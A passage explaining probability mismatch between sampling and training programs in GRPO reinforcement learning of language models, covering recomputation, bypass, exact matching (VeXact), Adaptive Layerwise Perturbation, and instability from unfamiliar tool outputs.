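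The same researchers then trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO, making several updates per batch. This requires the probability that each token had when the model sampled it, and there are two common ways to get it:

- **Recomputation** asks the training program for the probability. The reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 in the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and later dropped to almost zero.
- **Bypass** uses the probability recorded by the sampling program. The reward fell to about 0.4 but did not drop to zero.

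With VeXact, the two probabilities are identical, and the reward stayed around 0.93. VeXact also did better in runs with two other random seeds and with a small Llama model, though all of these experiments involved mathematics.

Recomputation fails because it treats the rollouts as if the training program had sampled them. Bypass uses the right recorded probabilities, but it still calculates the update with the training program, so the update may improve that program without improving the one that generates the text. In the first ten steps of a run on GSM8K, 17.3% of the tokens' log-probabilities moved in the opposite direction from the one their rewards should have produced, compared with none under VeXact.

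Average measures can fail to show the early damage. Under recomputation, the estimated KL divergence between the old and updated models stayed almost flat for 700 steps, while the reward was already falling.

Correction can work well if developers tune it carefully. The best combination capped the token weights and discarded whole rollouts with too much accumulated mismatch, and it came close to the VeXact run. But discarding rollouts can lose useful information, and the thresholds are hard to choose without an exact reference. Exact matching also makes sampling slower, because it fixes the order of every sum.

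The size of the mismatch also depends on the training itself. *Beyond Precision* (2026) reports that the mismatch changes with the model's weights and that smaller updates can suppress it. Lowering the learning rate may therefore help even if both programs stay the same.

### Adding noise to the updates

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Layerwise Perturbation* (ALP), try to make training tolerate mismatch instead of removing it. When computing updates, ALP adds small random numbers to the hidden states, the values that pass from one layer of the network to the next, and training adjusts the amount of noise. The rollouts come from the ordinary model, so ALP adds no sampling noise to them.

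The idea is to favour weights that still work when the internal values change slightly. A model whose probabilities change sharply in response to a tiny disturbance will turn small rounding differences into large ratios. Ye and colleagues prove a bound on the divergence between the perturbed model and the sampling program that contains the term

(size of the mismatch)² / (size of the added noise)²

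More noise shrinks this term, but too much distorts the model's predictions and enlarges another part of the bound. The proof treats the mismatch as a small random disturbance to the model's internal values, which only approximates how rounding errors behave.

The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests. "Masking" means ignoring tokens or rollouts with extreme ratios. For masking and ALP, the table shows the better of the versions tested.

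| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-7B with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 35.8% | 66.2% | 46.6% |
| Bypass | 34.8% | 64.1% | 46.7% |
| Masking | 36.4% | 65.3% | 48.7% |
| ALP | 37.9% | 67.5% | 50.5% |

ALP had the highest average each time, by 1.3 to 1.8 points. Choosing the better version after the fact slightly inflates its lead, but where Ye and colleagues tested two versions, both beat every other method. The older corrections were less dependable. On Qwen3-4B, bypass and masking both scored lower than ordinary GRPO.

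Results depended on where the noise was added. In the experiment with Python, adding it to all the layers gave 50.5%, while adding it to only a few gave between 48.3% and 48.7%, no better than masking. In the experiments without tools, adding noise only to the final scores worked worst. Temperature rescales those same scores, so noise in the hidden states seems to have an effect that extra randomness at the output does not.

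ALP makes training more stable and raises scores, but all these tests used temperature 1, so they do not establish whether it makes a model more tolerant of higher temperatures. Ye and colleagues also did not plant errors in the models' reasoning, so ALP's effect on recovery from errors is unknown.

### Unfamiliar tool outputs

Large ratios can also arise without rounding differences. When a model calls a tool, such as a search engine or a Python interpreter, the result becomes part of the prefix even though the model did not write it. Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) argues that these prefixes are often unfamiliar to the reference model, which assigns low probability to what the trained model writes next.

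The ratio in this case compares the trained model with an earlier reference version of itself. The two have different weights, so their probabilities would differ even if every calculation were exact. The variance of the updates depends on the average squared ratio, which a few extreme values can dominate. Suppose the ratio is 1 for 90% of tokens and 5 for the 10% that follow tool outputs. The average squared ratio is then 0.9 + 2.5 = 3.4, and the 10% account for almost three quarters of it.

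In a small experiment, Microsoft tracked the 95th percentile of the size of the log-ratio. It grew steadily in text that followed tool outputs but stayed level or fell elsewhere. The overall loss, reward and entropy showed no warning signs during this time. Restricting what the tools could return suppressed the growth, which supports the idea that unfamiliar prefixes caused it.

The experiment was too small and short to show how often this causes a training run to fail, and it included no benchmark scores. It does suggest monitoring the ratios after tool calls separately from the rest. Lowering the rollout temperature would not remove the problem, because even a model that always chose its most probable token could receive an unexpected result from a tool.
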